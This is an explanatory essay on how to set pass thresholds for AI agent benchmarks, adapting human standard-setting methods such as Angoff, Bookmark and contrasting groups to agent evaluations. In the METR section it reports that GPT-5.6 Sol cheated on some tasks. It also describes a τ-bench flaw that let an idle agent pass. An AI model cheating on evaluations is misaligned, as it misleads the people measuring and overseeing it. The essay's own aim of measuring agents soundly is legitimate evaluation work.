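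The ranking changes much less. Either Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 is first or tied for first at every cutoff. The order becomes noticeably less stable only at 95%, where two agents pass nothing.

The floor makes little difference at the 85% cutoff because a deliverable that averages 4.25 rarely has a component below 3. Removing the floor would pass only five more deliverables, and raising it from 3 to 4 would lower the overall pass rate from 31.7% to 28.8%. The floor would probably matter more at a 75% cutoff, but Huang and colleagues varied it only at 85%.

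### Why a stable ranking can't justify a pass rate

The high rank correlations are evidence that the choice of cutoff has little effect on which agents rank higher. That is enough for the comparisons Glass recommended, such as whether Opus 5.5 is better than GPT-5.5, but it does not establish that 85% is a sound threshold.

A ranking of agents isn't enough to support a claim about the share of acceptable work. Opus 5.5 does satisfactory work on 86% of everyday tasks if the cutoff is 75%, but on only 12% if the cutoff is 95%. Both figures describe the same 77 deliverables, and Opus 5.5 is at or near the top of the ranking in both cases. Because the ranking is much the same at either cutoff, it can't be used to decide which figure is right.

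Nobody asked users which finished deliverables they would accept and compared their answers with the 85% cutoff. Two people independently scored 72 components to check the AI judge's scoring, but this helps to show only whether a component deserves a 3 or a 4. Without the comparison with users' answers, the finding that 32% of runs meet the benchmark's standard doesn't show that agents complete about a third of everyday tasks satisfactorily.

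Brueckner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own study. Their judges agree closely on the ranking of the nine models but disagree about how good the work is, so the researchers treat the ranking as reproducible and the absolute level of quality as dependent on the judging panel.

Even the ranking is less secure than a correlation of 0.97 suggests, because a correlation across 19 agents of very different quality can stay high while close competitors trade places. GPT-6 Sol beats GPT-5.6 Sol by almost eight percentage points at the 80% cutoff, but loses by four at 85% and by ten at 90%. A buyer comparing those two could therefore choose differently depending on the cutoff.

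When a benchmark has only a few tasks, the cutoff can change which model ranks first. In DeliverBench, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each pass 4 of the 11 projects at the cutoff of 75. If we apply a cutoff of 70 to the published scores, GPT-5.6 Sol wins by five projects to four, while at 80 Claude wins by two to none. Nobody has given a reason for choosing 75, so nobody can say which of these results to believe. The average scores, 65.0 for Claude and 63.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, are a better basis for comparing the two.

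### When the check itself is faulty

All of this assumes that the scores are sound, and sometimes they aren't. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) audited ten agent benchmarks and found validity flaws in seven. In τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service requests, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

The cause was how the benchmark checks success. In some tasks a customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a ticket that doesn't qualify. A good agent refuses and leaves the booking records as they were. The check compares the final records with the correct ones, finds no difference and passes the agent. An agent that never replies also leaves the records untouched, so it passes too. No task threshold could fix this, because both agents get the same result from the check, and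 an agent that had done no work would pass a suite threshold of 35%.

Running an idle agent through a benchmark is an easy way to find such faults. EverydayBench would score an idle agent correctly, since a missing output gets zero. More recent reviews suggest the wider problem persists. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed another eight benchmarks in October 2026, verified one, judged three to be flawed, and could not reach a verdict on the other four because there was too little published information.

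A benchmark's designers can also test its grader by planting errors. Huang and colleagues took claims that their grader had matched to a web page and either altered them, for example by changing a price or a name, or swapped the page for another. The grader flagged 428 of the 472 faults (91%), but it also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims. It did worst on changed values such as prices, where it missed 17 of 120. The wrong market size in the heat pump report is an error of this kind, and if the grader misses it, the report can pass any cutoff, including 100%.

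## Setting a threshold by judging the tasks

A benchmark designer who can't justify a pass mark of 85% over 80% could use the tasks themselves to set it. Experts go through the test, predict how often a borderline candidate would succeed at each task, and add up their predictions. The total is the score they expect a borderline candidate to get, so it becomes the pass mark. Most of the argument about this procedure is over whether experts can make these predictions.

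### Nedelsky's method

Nedelsky's method applies to multiple-choice questions. For each question, panelists cross out the answers that a borderline student would recognize as wrong. They assume that the student guesses among the rest, so the chance of a correct answer is one divided by the number of options left. If a question has five options and the student can rule out two, the chance is one in three. Cizek gives the example of a test with 50 such questions. With each chance rounded to 0.33, the total is 16.5, and the pass mark is rounded up to 17 because scores are whole numbers.

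The method allows no value between a 50% chance of answering correctly, for a student left with two options, and a 100% chance, for a student left with one. Shepard suggested that panelists rarely want to claim that every borderline student will answer a question correctly, so they settle for 50% and the pass marks come out low. This may be why state boards expected more landscape architects to pass when the licensing committee switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's.

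A market report has no options to cross out. For AI systems, Nedelsky's method could only help with multiple-choice tests of knowledge.

### Angoff's method

Angoff's 1971 method works for any task that a candidate either completes or doesn't. Panelists keep a "minimally acceptable person" in mind and decide whether that person would answer each question correctly. The number of yeses is the cut score. In a footnote, Angoff mentioned a variation in which panelists imagine many such people and estimate the proportion who would answer each question correctly. According to Cizek, this variation came to dominate practice.

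Suppose the consultancy wants a suite threshold for an agent and has five test tasks. One panelist makes these estimates:

| Task | Chance that a borderline agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| Extract sales figures from a spreadsheet | 0.9 |
| Summarize a subsidy scheme | 0.7 |
| Compare five competitors | 0.6 |
| Estimate the size of a market | 0.4 |
| Recommend a pricing strategy | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **2.9** |

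A borderline agent should complete 2.9 of the five tasks on average, which gives a cut score of 58%. An agent would therefore need three successes to pass. With a full panel, the organizers average the panelists' totals.

The estimates give a threshold, but five tasks are too few to show whether an agent should pass. If the task results are independent, an agent with exactly the estimated chances of success passes 66% of the time, and one with a 40% chance on every task passes 32% of the time.

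Most organizers now use a modified version with two or more rounds. Panelists rate the questions alone, see one another's ratings, and then rate again. Often they also see what share of real candidates answered each question correctly. Some specialists object to this because the cut score is supposed to express what people should be able to do, and real results pull it toward what they already do. Cizek reproduces the ratings of 13 panelists for a ten-question test. Their final average is 73.8%, so a candidate needs eight correct answers to pass.

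### Ebel's method

Angoff's method doesn't account for some tasks mattering more than others. In Ebel's method, panelists sort the questions by difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and by relevance (essential, important, acceptable or questionable). For each of the 12 combinations, they estimate what percentage of its questions a borderline candidate would answer correctly. The cut score is the average of these percentages, weighted by the number of questions in each group.

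In Cizek's example, five panelists sort 100 questions by difficulty and relevance. They expect a borderline candidate to answer all the easy essential questions, 90% of the easy important ones and 70% of the medium important ones, and so on down to 30% of the hard questions of questionable relevance. The weighted average is 75.26%, so a candidate needs 76 correct answers to pass.

Critics ask why a test should include questions of doubtful relevance. Panelists may also struggle to separate difficulty from relevance, and they are guessing at difficulty when the examiners often have data on it. *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* adds that the sorting makes this method more burdensome than other methods.

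A more serious problem for agent evaluations is that relevance affects the cut score but not how the test is scored. About 19 of the 100 questions in Cizek's example are essential, and the panel expects a borderline candidate to get all of them right. Yet a candidate could miss all 19, answer the other 81 correctly and pass comfortably. If the consultancy considers a correct market size essential, it would have to make that a separate requirement, because an agent that gets it wrong could still pass under Ebel's method.

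### How well experts predict success

In 1993 a report for the US National Academy of Education examined how panels had used a modified Angoff method on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the federal test that tracks what American pupils know. As Cizek recounts, the report called the method "fundamentally flawed" and recommended abandoning it for that test. It expressed doubt that panelists could form a picture of a borderline pupil and keep it in mind through a long series of questions. Cizek replied in 1996 that researchers had hardly tested whether they could.

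In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own 724 pupils would do on a 50-question district science test. The teachers predicted the results of the whole group better than those of the borderline pupils, but they weren't very accurate for either. This is strong evidence against the method, because the teachers knew their pupils, whereas most panelists have to imagine a candidate.

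Panelists also tend to overestimate performance on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones, according to research cited in *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (Lin, 2006). On a balanced test these errors can cancel out. If the table gives the true chances for the five consultancy tasks, a panelist who instead writes down 0.8, 0.65, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.4 still gets the correct total of 2.9.

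On a suite of hard tasks, the errors all raise the threshold. Suppose a borderline agent's true chances are 0.4 on two tasks and 0.3 on three. The threshold should be the average, 34%, but a panelist who makes the same errors would set it at 42%. Agent benchmarks are prone to this problem because designers, such as those at Epoch AI, drop tasks that agents have mastered.

Lin quotes Zieky's suggestion that panelists may simply be giving their opinion of how well a candidate would have to do to be acceptable, rather than predicting how candidates will do. Poor predictions would then matter less, because the ratings would express a requirement. In the method Jaeger built on this idea, panelists decide whether every examinee should be able to answer each question, so they don't have to predict anything. He took the median result for each group with a stake in the test and recommended the lowest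 median as the cut score. But panelists can only answer yes or no, and Cizek cites evidence that the resulting cut scores may be somewhat less reliable.

Defenders of Angoff's method reply that a well-trained panel with real data can still set a sensible threshold. *Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (Lee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2018) describes a case at the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles. Students there examine eight people trained to play patients, who record on a checklist what each student did. From 2011 to 2015 the school used rather arbitrary cut scores, and in most of those years it failed nearly 30% of the class.

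Six clinicians then estimated what percentage of minimally competent students would carry out each item on the checklist. To picture such students, they recalled former students they would have hesitated either to pass or to fail. They discussed their estimates, looked at an earlier class's results on the same items, and revised the estimates where they saw a need. The overall cut score stayed at 57%, but the one for physical examination fell from 51% to 48% and the one for dealing with patients rose from 58% to 63%.

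The failure rate fell from 29% in 2015 to 5% in 2016, though these were different classes. A fairer comparison applies both sets of cut scores to the 170 students from 2016 who also took the national clinical skills examination. The old cut scores would have failed 28 of them, and the new ones failed seven. On most other measures, the 21 students who failed only under the old cut scores did about as well as those who passed under both. This suggests that many of the students who failed under the old cut scores should have passed.

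The evidence about false passes is weaker. Seven of the 170 students failed the national examination, and six of those seven had passed the school's examination under the new cut scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new standards produced no false passes, which is hard to reconcile with that result. They also found a correlation of 0.78 between the cut scores and the difficulty of the cases, but the clinicians had seen how earlier students did on those cases. The study is therefore good evidence that a panel can set a workable threshold with the help of real results, but little evidence that it could have done so without them.

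### Bookmark and item response theory

In the Bookmark method, which dates from 1996, organizers print the questions in a booklet, one to a page, ordered from easiest to hardest by real test results, so panelists don't have to estimate difficulty. A question worth several points appears once for each point a candidate can earn. Panelists start at the front and place a bookmark at the first question that a borderline candidate would probably get wrong. According to Lin, 31 US states had used the method by 2003.

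Organizers have to define "probably" as a number, and they usually choose two-thirds. This number, called the response probability, is the chance of success that counts as being able to do a task. *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) shows a page from a high school reading test with a question about which subheading best fits two paragraphs on a fire in Yellowstone. A note at the top gives 1.725 as the ability a student needs for a 67% chance of answering correctly.

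That figure comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that place the ability of candidates and the difficulty of tasks on the same scale. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, the chance of success P depends only on the gap between ability, θ, and difficulty, δ:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The unit of the scale is the logit, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.72. Rearranging the formula gives the ability needed for any chosen chance of success:

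θ = δ + ln(P / (1 − P))

To turn a bookmark into a cut score, the organizers apply this formula to the difficulty of the last question before the bookmark. With a response probability of 50%, the final term is zero, so the cut score equals that question's difficulty. With a probability of two-thirds, the odds of success are two to one, so the cut score is ln 2, or about 0.69 logits, above the question's difficulty. With 80%, the odds are four to one, so it is ln 4, or about 1.39 logits, above.

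Suppose five tasks have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 logits, and a panelist places the bookmark just after the middle one. The table shows the cut score for each response probability, and the share of the five tasks that an agent whose ability equals the cut score would complete on average.

| Response probability | Cut score in logits | Equivalent share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
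| Two-thirds | 0.69 | 62% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 73% |

The same bookmark can therefore lead to a suite threshold of 50% or 73%. Researchers have given mathematical reasons for different values. Under the Rasch model, a task gives the most information about a candidate's ability when the chance of success, P, is 50%, because P(1 − P) is greatest there. If we count only the information from correct answers, the quantity becomes P²(1 − P), which is greatest when P is two-thirds. But neither calculation shows how reliable a buyer needs an agent to be.

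### Whether panelists allow for the response probability

In theory, the choice of success rate shouldn't affect the cut score. A borderline candidate can complete fewer tasks at least 80% of the time than at least 50% of the time, so panelists working with 80% should place their bookmarks closer to the front of the booklet. The cut score stays the same if they move the bookmarks by the right amount.

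An experiment in the US National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) found that they don't. A committee setting performance levels for a national survey of adult literacy gave different groups of panelists different response probabilities, with booklets and instructions to match. Some of the largest differences were on the 42 questions about using numbers, which nine or ten panelists judged at each response probability. The table gives their median results for the line between "basic" and "intermediate" literacy.

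| Response probability | Bookmark at question | Cut score | Adults below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26 | 284 | 52% |
| 67% | 25 | 307 | 68% |
| 80% | 30 | 349 | 89% |

The panelists working with 80% placed their bookmarks latest, when they should have placed them earliest. The results for reading prose were less extreme, with 48%, 44% and 56% of adults below the same line. Across the whole experiment, most differences between bookmarks were not statistically significant, while most differences between cut scores were.

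In *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned experts to use a response probability of 67% or 80%. The two groups produced substantially different cut scores, and the researchers question whether experts can make the consistent judgments the method needs.

The National Research Council committee kept the method anyway. It pointed out that people in general have trouble with probabilities, and that it had chosen its panelists carefully and given them clear instructions. In a questionnaire, 27 of 37 panelists correctly described which way they would move their bookmarks if the response probability changed. The committee adopted the usual response probability of 67%, but thought 80% was better suited to decisions such as licensing, where it's important to be sure that a person has mastered a skill.

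This defence shows that the procedure was careful, but the choice of response probability still largely determines the cut score. The person or body that adopts the threshold should therefore make that choice, and should see what the cut score would be at other response probabilities.

Even perfectly consistent panelists can't always express their judgments, because a booklet has gaps between the difficulties of its questions. If a panelist has an ability of 1.0 logits in mind but the nearest questions correspond to 0.6 and 1.5, no bookmark matches that judgment. Using data from a mathematics test, Wyse (2009) found in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting* that gaps and inconsistent ratings could greatly change the share of pupils above an individual panelist's line, under both Angoff's method and a variant of Bookmark. The effect on the whole panel's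 line was usually small, except at the lower performance levels.

### Success levels in METR's and Irregular's evaluations

Agent evaluators make the same choice when they summarize what an agent can do. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Human working time corresponds to difficulty, and the success level to the response probability.

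The time horizons at the two levels can be far apart. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, METR's estimates were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. If a buyer had required a time horizon of at least one hour, GPT-5 would have passed easily at 50%, failed badly at 80% and just missed at two-thirds. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, and the log-odds of success are 0 at 50%, ln 2 at two-thirds and ln 4 at 80%. Because ln 2 is half of ln 4, the two-thirds horizon is the geometric mean of the other two, or about 59 minutes.

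Most of METR's tasks are now too easy for newer models, leaving few at the difficulty where evaluators need to set thresholds. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that it has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) warned that the abilities used in AI research are getting harder to measure.

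The result also depends on what counts as success. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

The AI security company Irregular uses a similar rule but requires a much lower success rate. In its *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, evaluators group their tests by difficulty, run each one several times and plot the success rate at each level. They choose a rate in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty where the curve crosses it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 98% of tests at level 1, 85% at level 2, 55% at level 3, 20% at level 4 and 4% at level 5. The highest level it reaches is 2 if we require 80% success, 3 if we require 50% and 4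 if we require 10%.

A 10% success rate would be far too low for the consultancy, which would have to throw away nine reports out of ten. It makes more sense for a dangerous ability such as breaking into a computer network, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. The right success level therefore depends on how much a failure harms the user and whether the user can recognize it. For reports that go to clients unchecked, even 80% is too low, since one in five would be bad.

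### When a task bank can support a bookmark

A Bookmark panel for agents needs tasks ordered by difficulty, and the order that suits people may be wrong for agents. An agent may fail a task that takes a person ten minutes and complete one that takes two hours. If the booklet orders tasks by human working time, an agent could fail tasks before the bookmark and pass tasks after it, so the bookmark's position would be a poor measure of what the agent can do.

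The alternative is to build a calibrated task bank by running many agents on the tasks and estimating difficulty from their results. This works only if roughly the same tasks are hard for different agents. An evaluator can check this by calibrating the bank twice, each time with a different developer's agents, and comparing the two difficulty orders. If a task is near the front of one booklet and near the back of the other, a single scale of ability doesn't describe these agents, and a bookmark has no clear meaning. The bank also needs many tasks close to the likely threshold, and its difficulty estimates must be updated as agents change. A benchmark run on only three agents can't meet these requirements.

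Panelists may still dispute the order. Lin reports that 15% of the panelists for a high school examination in Alaska disagreed with it. The order also reflects difficulty rather than importance. If estimating a market correctly were one of the hardest tasks in the booklet, a panelist would have to leave it after the bookmark even though every client needs it.

A calibrated bank also helps Angoff panels because it can expose contradictory ratings. MacCann and Stanley show how organizers can use item response theory to give judges feedback under both methods. Suppose a panelist gives a borderline agent a 90% chance of success on a task with a difficulty of −1 logit and a 30% chance on one with a difficulty of 1. Under the Rasch model, an agent with a 30% chance on the harder task has a 76% chance on the easier one, so the panelist can't have had one consistent agent in mind and should review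 both ratings.

The panel's picture of a borderline agent can be consistent and still be arbitrary, because there is no familiar type of borderline agent to base it on. The panel could base it on results from existing agents, but that would pull the threshold toward what agents can do now, and the buyer's needs don't change when agents improve. Angoff ratings of whole agent tasks are therefore a weak basis for a suite threshold.

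### Angoff ratings for rubric criteria

Angoff's method works better for agents when panelists rate rubric criteria, because they then have to picture a borderline report rather than a borderline agent. For each criterion, the organizers can ask, "Of 100 reports that are only just fit to send, how many would meet this?"

The rubric for the heat pump report has 20 one-point criteria. The senior analysts might decide that every borderline report meets six of them, including a correct market size, that 80% of borderline reports meet each of another eight, and that 60% meet each of the remaining six. The total is 6 + 6.4 + 3.6 = 16. The consultancy could then explain why its cut score is 16 rather than 15 or 17, and a critic could dispute the estimate for any criterion.

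However, the heat pump report scored 17 and would still pass with the wrong market size. The analysts said that no acceptable report contains that error, but adding up the estimates lets points for other criteria make up for it. They should therefore require every report to meet any criterion they rate at 100%, and use the total only for the rest. Here, a report would have to meet all six essential criteria and at least ten of the other 14.

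Panelists can also rate components with more than two possible scores by estimating the average score of a borderline deliverable. In *PRO-Angoff method for remote standard setting*, panelists estimated how borderline patients would answer each question in a questionnaire about digestive disease, and could choose half points between the listed answers. A panel could do the same for the five-point component scores in EverydayBench. If panelists expected a barely satisfactory travel plan to earn 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3 on four equally weighted components, the cut score would be 75%. That would pass many more deliverables than the 85% that the benchmark's designers chose.

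These ratings are still predictions, and consultants may be no better at making them than Impara and Plake's teachers were. But the consultancy can check them against its own files. It could ask analysts who haven't seen the ratings to pick 30 past reports that were only just fit to send, and count how many meet each criterion. If the panel expected 80% of such reports to give dates for their sources and only 40% do, the estimate is wrong and the cut score should come down.

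## Setting a threshold by judging finished work

If senior analysts can pick out 30 past reports that were only just fit to send, the consultancy could set its cut score from those reports instead of from predictions. In several standard-setting methods of this kind, panelists judge whether real work is good enough, and the organizers then calculate which rubric score best matches the verdicts. Zieky and Perie prefer these methods to Angoff's and similar ones wherever qualified judges can observe the work, because people are more used to judging whether someone's work is adequate than to predicting how an imaginary candidate would do.

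### Judging people and judging work

In the older versions, panelists judge people they already know. For example, a teacher names the pupils whose reading is adequate, and the organizers look up how those pupils scored on the test. The teacher has to know what each pupil can do at the time of the test and what the standard requires. Zieky and Perie warn that irrelevant things can influence such judgments, such as a pupil's handwriting or whether they hand in homework on time.

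Nobody knows an AI agent the way a teacher knows a pupil. An analyst who has used one for six months has seen it do only the tasks they chose to give it, and good work on those is weak evidence of how well it would do others. The developer may also have replaced the model twice in that time, in which case the analyst's opinion would cover a mixture of versions.

A single report from an agent doesn't change, and a panelist can read all of it, so the method of judging work samples applies directly to agents. In educational testing, judges use this method when the test itself is the best evidence of a skill, for example by reading pupils' essays. They should not see the scores, because a judge who knows how the first few essays scored may start comparing scores instead of applying the standard.

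It is also easier to collect work from agents than from pupils. An evaluator can have agents write 500 reports on the same subject, score them all with an automated grader and give the panel whichever reports it needs.

### Sixty heat pump reports

Suppose several agents and a few of the consultancy's own staff write reports on the heat pump market. An automated grader scores them on the 20-point rubric, and the organizers choose five reports at each score from 9 to 20. A panel of analysts sorts these 60 reports into unacceptable, borderline and acceptable without knowing their scores or who wrote them. The panel also decides whether it would send each borderline report to a client if it had to choose. The numbers in the table are invented.

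| Rubric score | Unacceptable | Borderline | Acceptable | Panel would send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| 14 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 of 5 |
| 16 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 5 |
| 17 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 of 5 |
| 18 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| 19 to 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **Total** | **30** | **11** | **19** | **24 of 60** |

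The unacceptable report with 17 points is the one that gives the wrong market size.

The borderline group method uses only the 11 borderline reports and takes their median score, 16, as the cut score. Zieky and Perie prefer the median to the mean because a report with an extreme score probably doesn't belong in the group. If the scores are widely spread, the panelists may have applied different standards or judged something the rubric doesn't measure.

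The contrasting groups method uses the yes-or-no verdicts on all 60 reports. The organizers work out what share of the reports at each score the panel would send, and look for the score where that share reaches 50%. With only five reports at each score, the share rises unevenly, from 40% at both 15 and 16 to 80% at 17. Organizers therefore fit a smooth curve, often a logistic one:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(s − c)))

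Here P is the chance that the panel would send a report with rubric score s, b is the steepness of the curve, and c is the score at which the chance is 50%. For these reports the best fit has b = 1.27 and c = 15.7, so the cut score is 15.7. Reading the curve at 50% treats false passes and false fails as equally harmful. The consultancy could choose another percentage if it considers one more harmful than the other.

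Borderline regression is common in medical schools. The organizers turn the overall ratings into numbers, find the straight line that best predicts the score from the rating, and read off the score at the borderline rating. If unacceptable counts as 1, borderline as 2 and acceptable as 3, the line for the 60 reports is:

rubric score = 8.7 + 3.2 × rating

At a rating of 2, this gives a cut score of 15.1, but the borderline reports average 15.4. The line falls below that average because it rises by the same amount at each step, while the averages rise by 3.5 points from unacceptable to borderline and by 2.8 from borderline to acceptable.

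### How far the three cut scores differ

The three results are within a point of one another. Reports earn only whole points, so a report needs 16 to pass under every method, unless the consultancy rounds 15.1 down to 15. In that case the five reports that scored 15 also pass, including three that the panel wouldn't send.

The next table adds a confidence interval for each cut score, at about the 93% level for the median and 95% for the others. Its last column gives the cut score after the organizers add 20 unacceptable reports by an outdated agent, four at each score from 4 to 8.

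| Method | Reports used | Cut score | Confidence interval | Cut score with 20 very poor reports added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline group | 11 | 16 | 14 to 17 | 16 |
| Contrasting groups | 60 | 15.7 | 14.9 to 16.5 | 15.7 |
| Borderline regression | 60 | 15.1 | 14.6 to 15.6 | 14.1 |

The borderline group method has the widest interval because it uses only 11 of the 60 reports. Regression has the narrowest, but its result depends most on which reports are in the sample. The added reports are too poor to help locate where acceptable work begins, yet they pull down the lower end of the regression line and reduce the cut score by a whole point.

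The borderline median depends much more than the logistic curve does on how many reports are sampled at each score. Suppose the organizers had included three times as many reports with scores of 17 and 18, and the panel had judged them in the same proportions as before. The borderline group would contain more high scores, so its median would rise to 17 even though the panel's standard hadn't changed. The logistic curve would hardly move, because the share of acceptable reports at each score would be the same. This is why Zieky and Perie can advise spreading the sample evenly over the likely range of cut scores for contrasting groups, provided that the reports chosen at each score are typical of that score.

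A weakness of contrasting groups is that the result depends on how borderline work is classified. If the panel hadn't given a yes-or-no verdict on those 11 reports, the organizers would have had to assign them to one side. Counting them all as acceptable would put the 50% point at 14.5 and the pass mark at 15, while counting them all as unacceptable would put the 50% point at 16.7 and the pass mark at 17. That difference in pass marks is larger than the one between the three methods. The organizers should decide how to classify borderline work before they see the data.

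### Narrowing the range with Body of Work

The panel spent much of its time on reports that nobody could disagree about. The Body of Work method, which dates from the early 1990s, avoids some of this by having panelists work in rounds. They judge everything that one student produced on a test, which gives the method its name.

As Zieky and Perie describe it, panelists practise on the work of five to eight students and then sort the work of about 30 more, chosen to cover the whole range of scores. In their example, every panelist puts work with fewer than 46 points in "basic" and work with 61 to 71 points in "proficient". The cut score must lie in between, so the organizers select another 20 to 30 pieces from that range for the final round. They then calculate the cut score as in the contrasting groups method.

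Organizers may look through as many as 1,000 pieces of scored work to choose the 40 or 50 for the panel, according to Cizek and colleagues. In their example, 20 panelists made 360 first-round ratings of 40 students' work on a 50-point language test. A logistic calculation put the three cut scores at about 20, 29 and 39 points. The ratings overlapped a great deal, and some work that one panelist rated basic had the same score as work that another rated advanced. Such overlap is common and often persists into later rounds.

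For the heat pump reports, a first round would have shown that the panel rejects every report scoring 11 points or lower and accepts every report scoring 19 or higher. The organizers could have spent the remaining hours on reports that scored from 12 to 18.

### What studies of human examinations found

Judging real performances can lead to a very different cut score from predicting them. *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* (Tappan, Freeland and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a test for physical therapy students at Northwestern University. Each of 85 students helped a person playing a patient to move in bed, while an examiner filled in a 48-item checklist. The examiner then passed or failed the student overall and noted whether the performance was borderline. A separate panel of nine set a cut score for the same checklist by Angoff's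 method. The last column of the table shows the results of applying each cut score to an earlier class of 92 students.

| Method | Cut score | Earlier students who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 67.8% | 98.9% |
| Contrasting groups | 83.3% | 71.7% |
| Borderline group | 86.1% | 60.9% |

Only 12 students were borderline and only 12 failed, so both of the higher cut scores rest on few cases. More seriously, the examiners' verdicts followed 14 checklist items that the panel considered essential for the patient's safety. Once Tappan and colleagues accounted for those items, the total score had no statistically significant relation to the verdict. When verdicts have little to do with a score, borderline students tend to score about the same as everyone else, which probably explains why the borderline cut score of 86.1% is so close to the earlier class's average of 88.1%.

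Tappan and colleagues preferred a rule with two cut scores, 85% on the safety items and 66.1% on the rest. Under this rule, 96.7% of the earlier class would have passed. Similarly, if a panel keeps rejecting high-scoring heat pump reports because the market size is wrong, the consultancy needs a separate requirement for a correct market size rather than a higher cut score.

The study doesn't prove that Angoff's cut score was the right one. Cizek and colleagues note that a difference between two methods can't show which of them is wrong. Even if the methods agreed, we could be sure only of their precision, not their accuracy.

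Methods that use the same judgments agree more closely. *Comparing the cut score for the borderline group method and borderline regression* applied both methods to 107 Korean medical students and found no significant difference in cut scores. The methods differed most at the station (one part of the examination) with the most widely spread scores and the highest share of borderline students.

Borderline regression also seems to tolerate some error in its assumptions. It treats the steps between ratings as equal, so a borderline pass is a quarter of the way up a five-point scale from fail to excellent. McGown, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories*, asked examiners at two British medical schools where they would place it. The 117 who gave usable answers put it a third of the way up on average. Correcting for this raised the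 overall pass mark by about one percentage point and failed one more student out of 1,191.

The choice of which rating counts as borderline matters more. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* used the rating "advanced beginner", while *Assessing the validity of an OSCE* used the midpoint of a six-point scale, 3.5, which isn't one of the six points. In the heat pump example, moving the borderline by half a rating would change the cut score by 1.6 points.

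The number of cases also limits the method. *Setting defensible standards in small cohort OSCEs* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) reports that many examiners consider borderline regression problematic with fewer than about 50 candidates. Some bodies also allow for measurement error. Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine, for example, adds one standard error of measurement to the pass mark (RCEM, *standard setting in an osce*).

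A borderline rating can also mean either that the work is close to the passing standard or that the rater couldn't tell how good it was. Shulruf, Damodaran and colleagues (2018) point out in *Enhancing the defensibility of examiners’ marks in high stake OSCEs* that examiners often give one when they don't have enough information to decide. An analyst who can't check the market size might likewise call a report borderline, even if it is excellent or useless. Panelists should have a separate "can't tell" option, and the organizers should leave reports rated that way out of the calculation.

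### AgentLens and Youden's index

An evaluator can also contrast two groups without asking a panel. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents pass SWE-bench's tests by a poor process, such as repeating similar edits until one works or never checking the patch. It scores each run, the record of an agent's steps on one task, from 0 to 100. The score depends on how closely the run resembles other successful runs on the same task and how steadily the agent moves from reading code to editing it to testing the result. A run that passes the tests but scores below 47 is a "lucky pass". Of 1,136 passing runs by eight models, 10.7% were lucky passes. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

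The cut score came from Youden's index, a measure that medical researchers use to choose thresholds for diagnostic tests. For any possible cut score, the index is:

J = (share of passing runs at or above the cut) − (share of failing runs at or above the cut)

In a pilot with 278 runs, the best cut score by this index was 46.4, and Sahoo and colleagues used 47 in the main study. Their method is similar to contrasting groups, but it uses test results instead of a panel's verdicts.

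The cut score that maximizes Youden's index (J) depends on the share of acceptable work in the sample, so it needn't be the point where half the work is acceptable. Lowering the cut score by a point increases J only if the share of acceptable reports among those this adds is higher than the share in the whole sample. In the heat pump example, a cut score of 15 accepts 23 of the 24 reports that the panel would send and 7 of the 36 that it wouldn't, so J is 0.958 − 0.194 = 0.764. Cut scores of 16 and 17 tie with it because 40% of the reports at scores of 15 and 16 are acceptable, the same share as in the whole sample. Adding the 20 very poor reports lowers the sample's share to 30%, and 15 becomes the single best cut score. When an evaluator uses the index, the mix of good and bad work in the sample therefore determines how much a false pass counts against a false fail.

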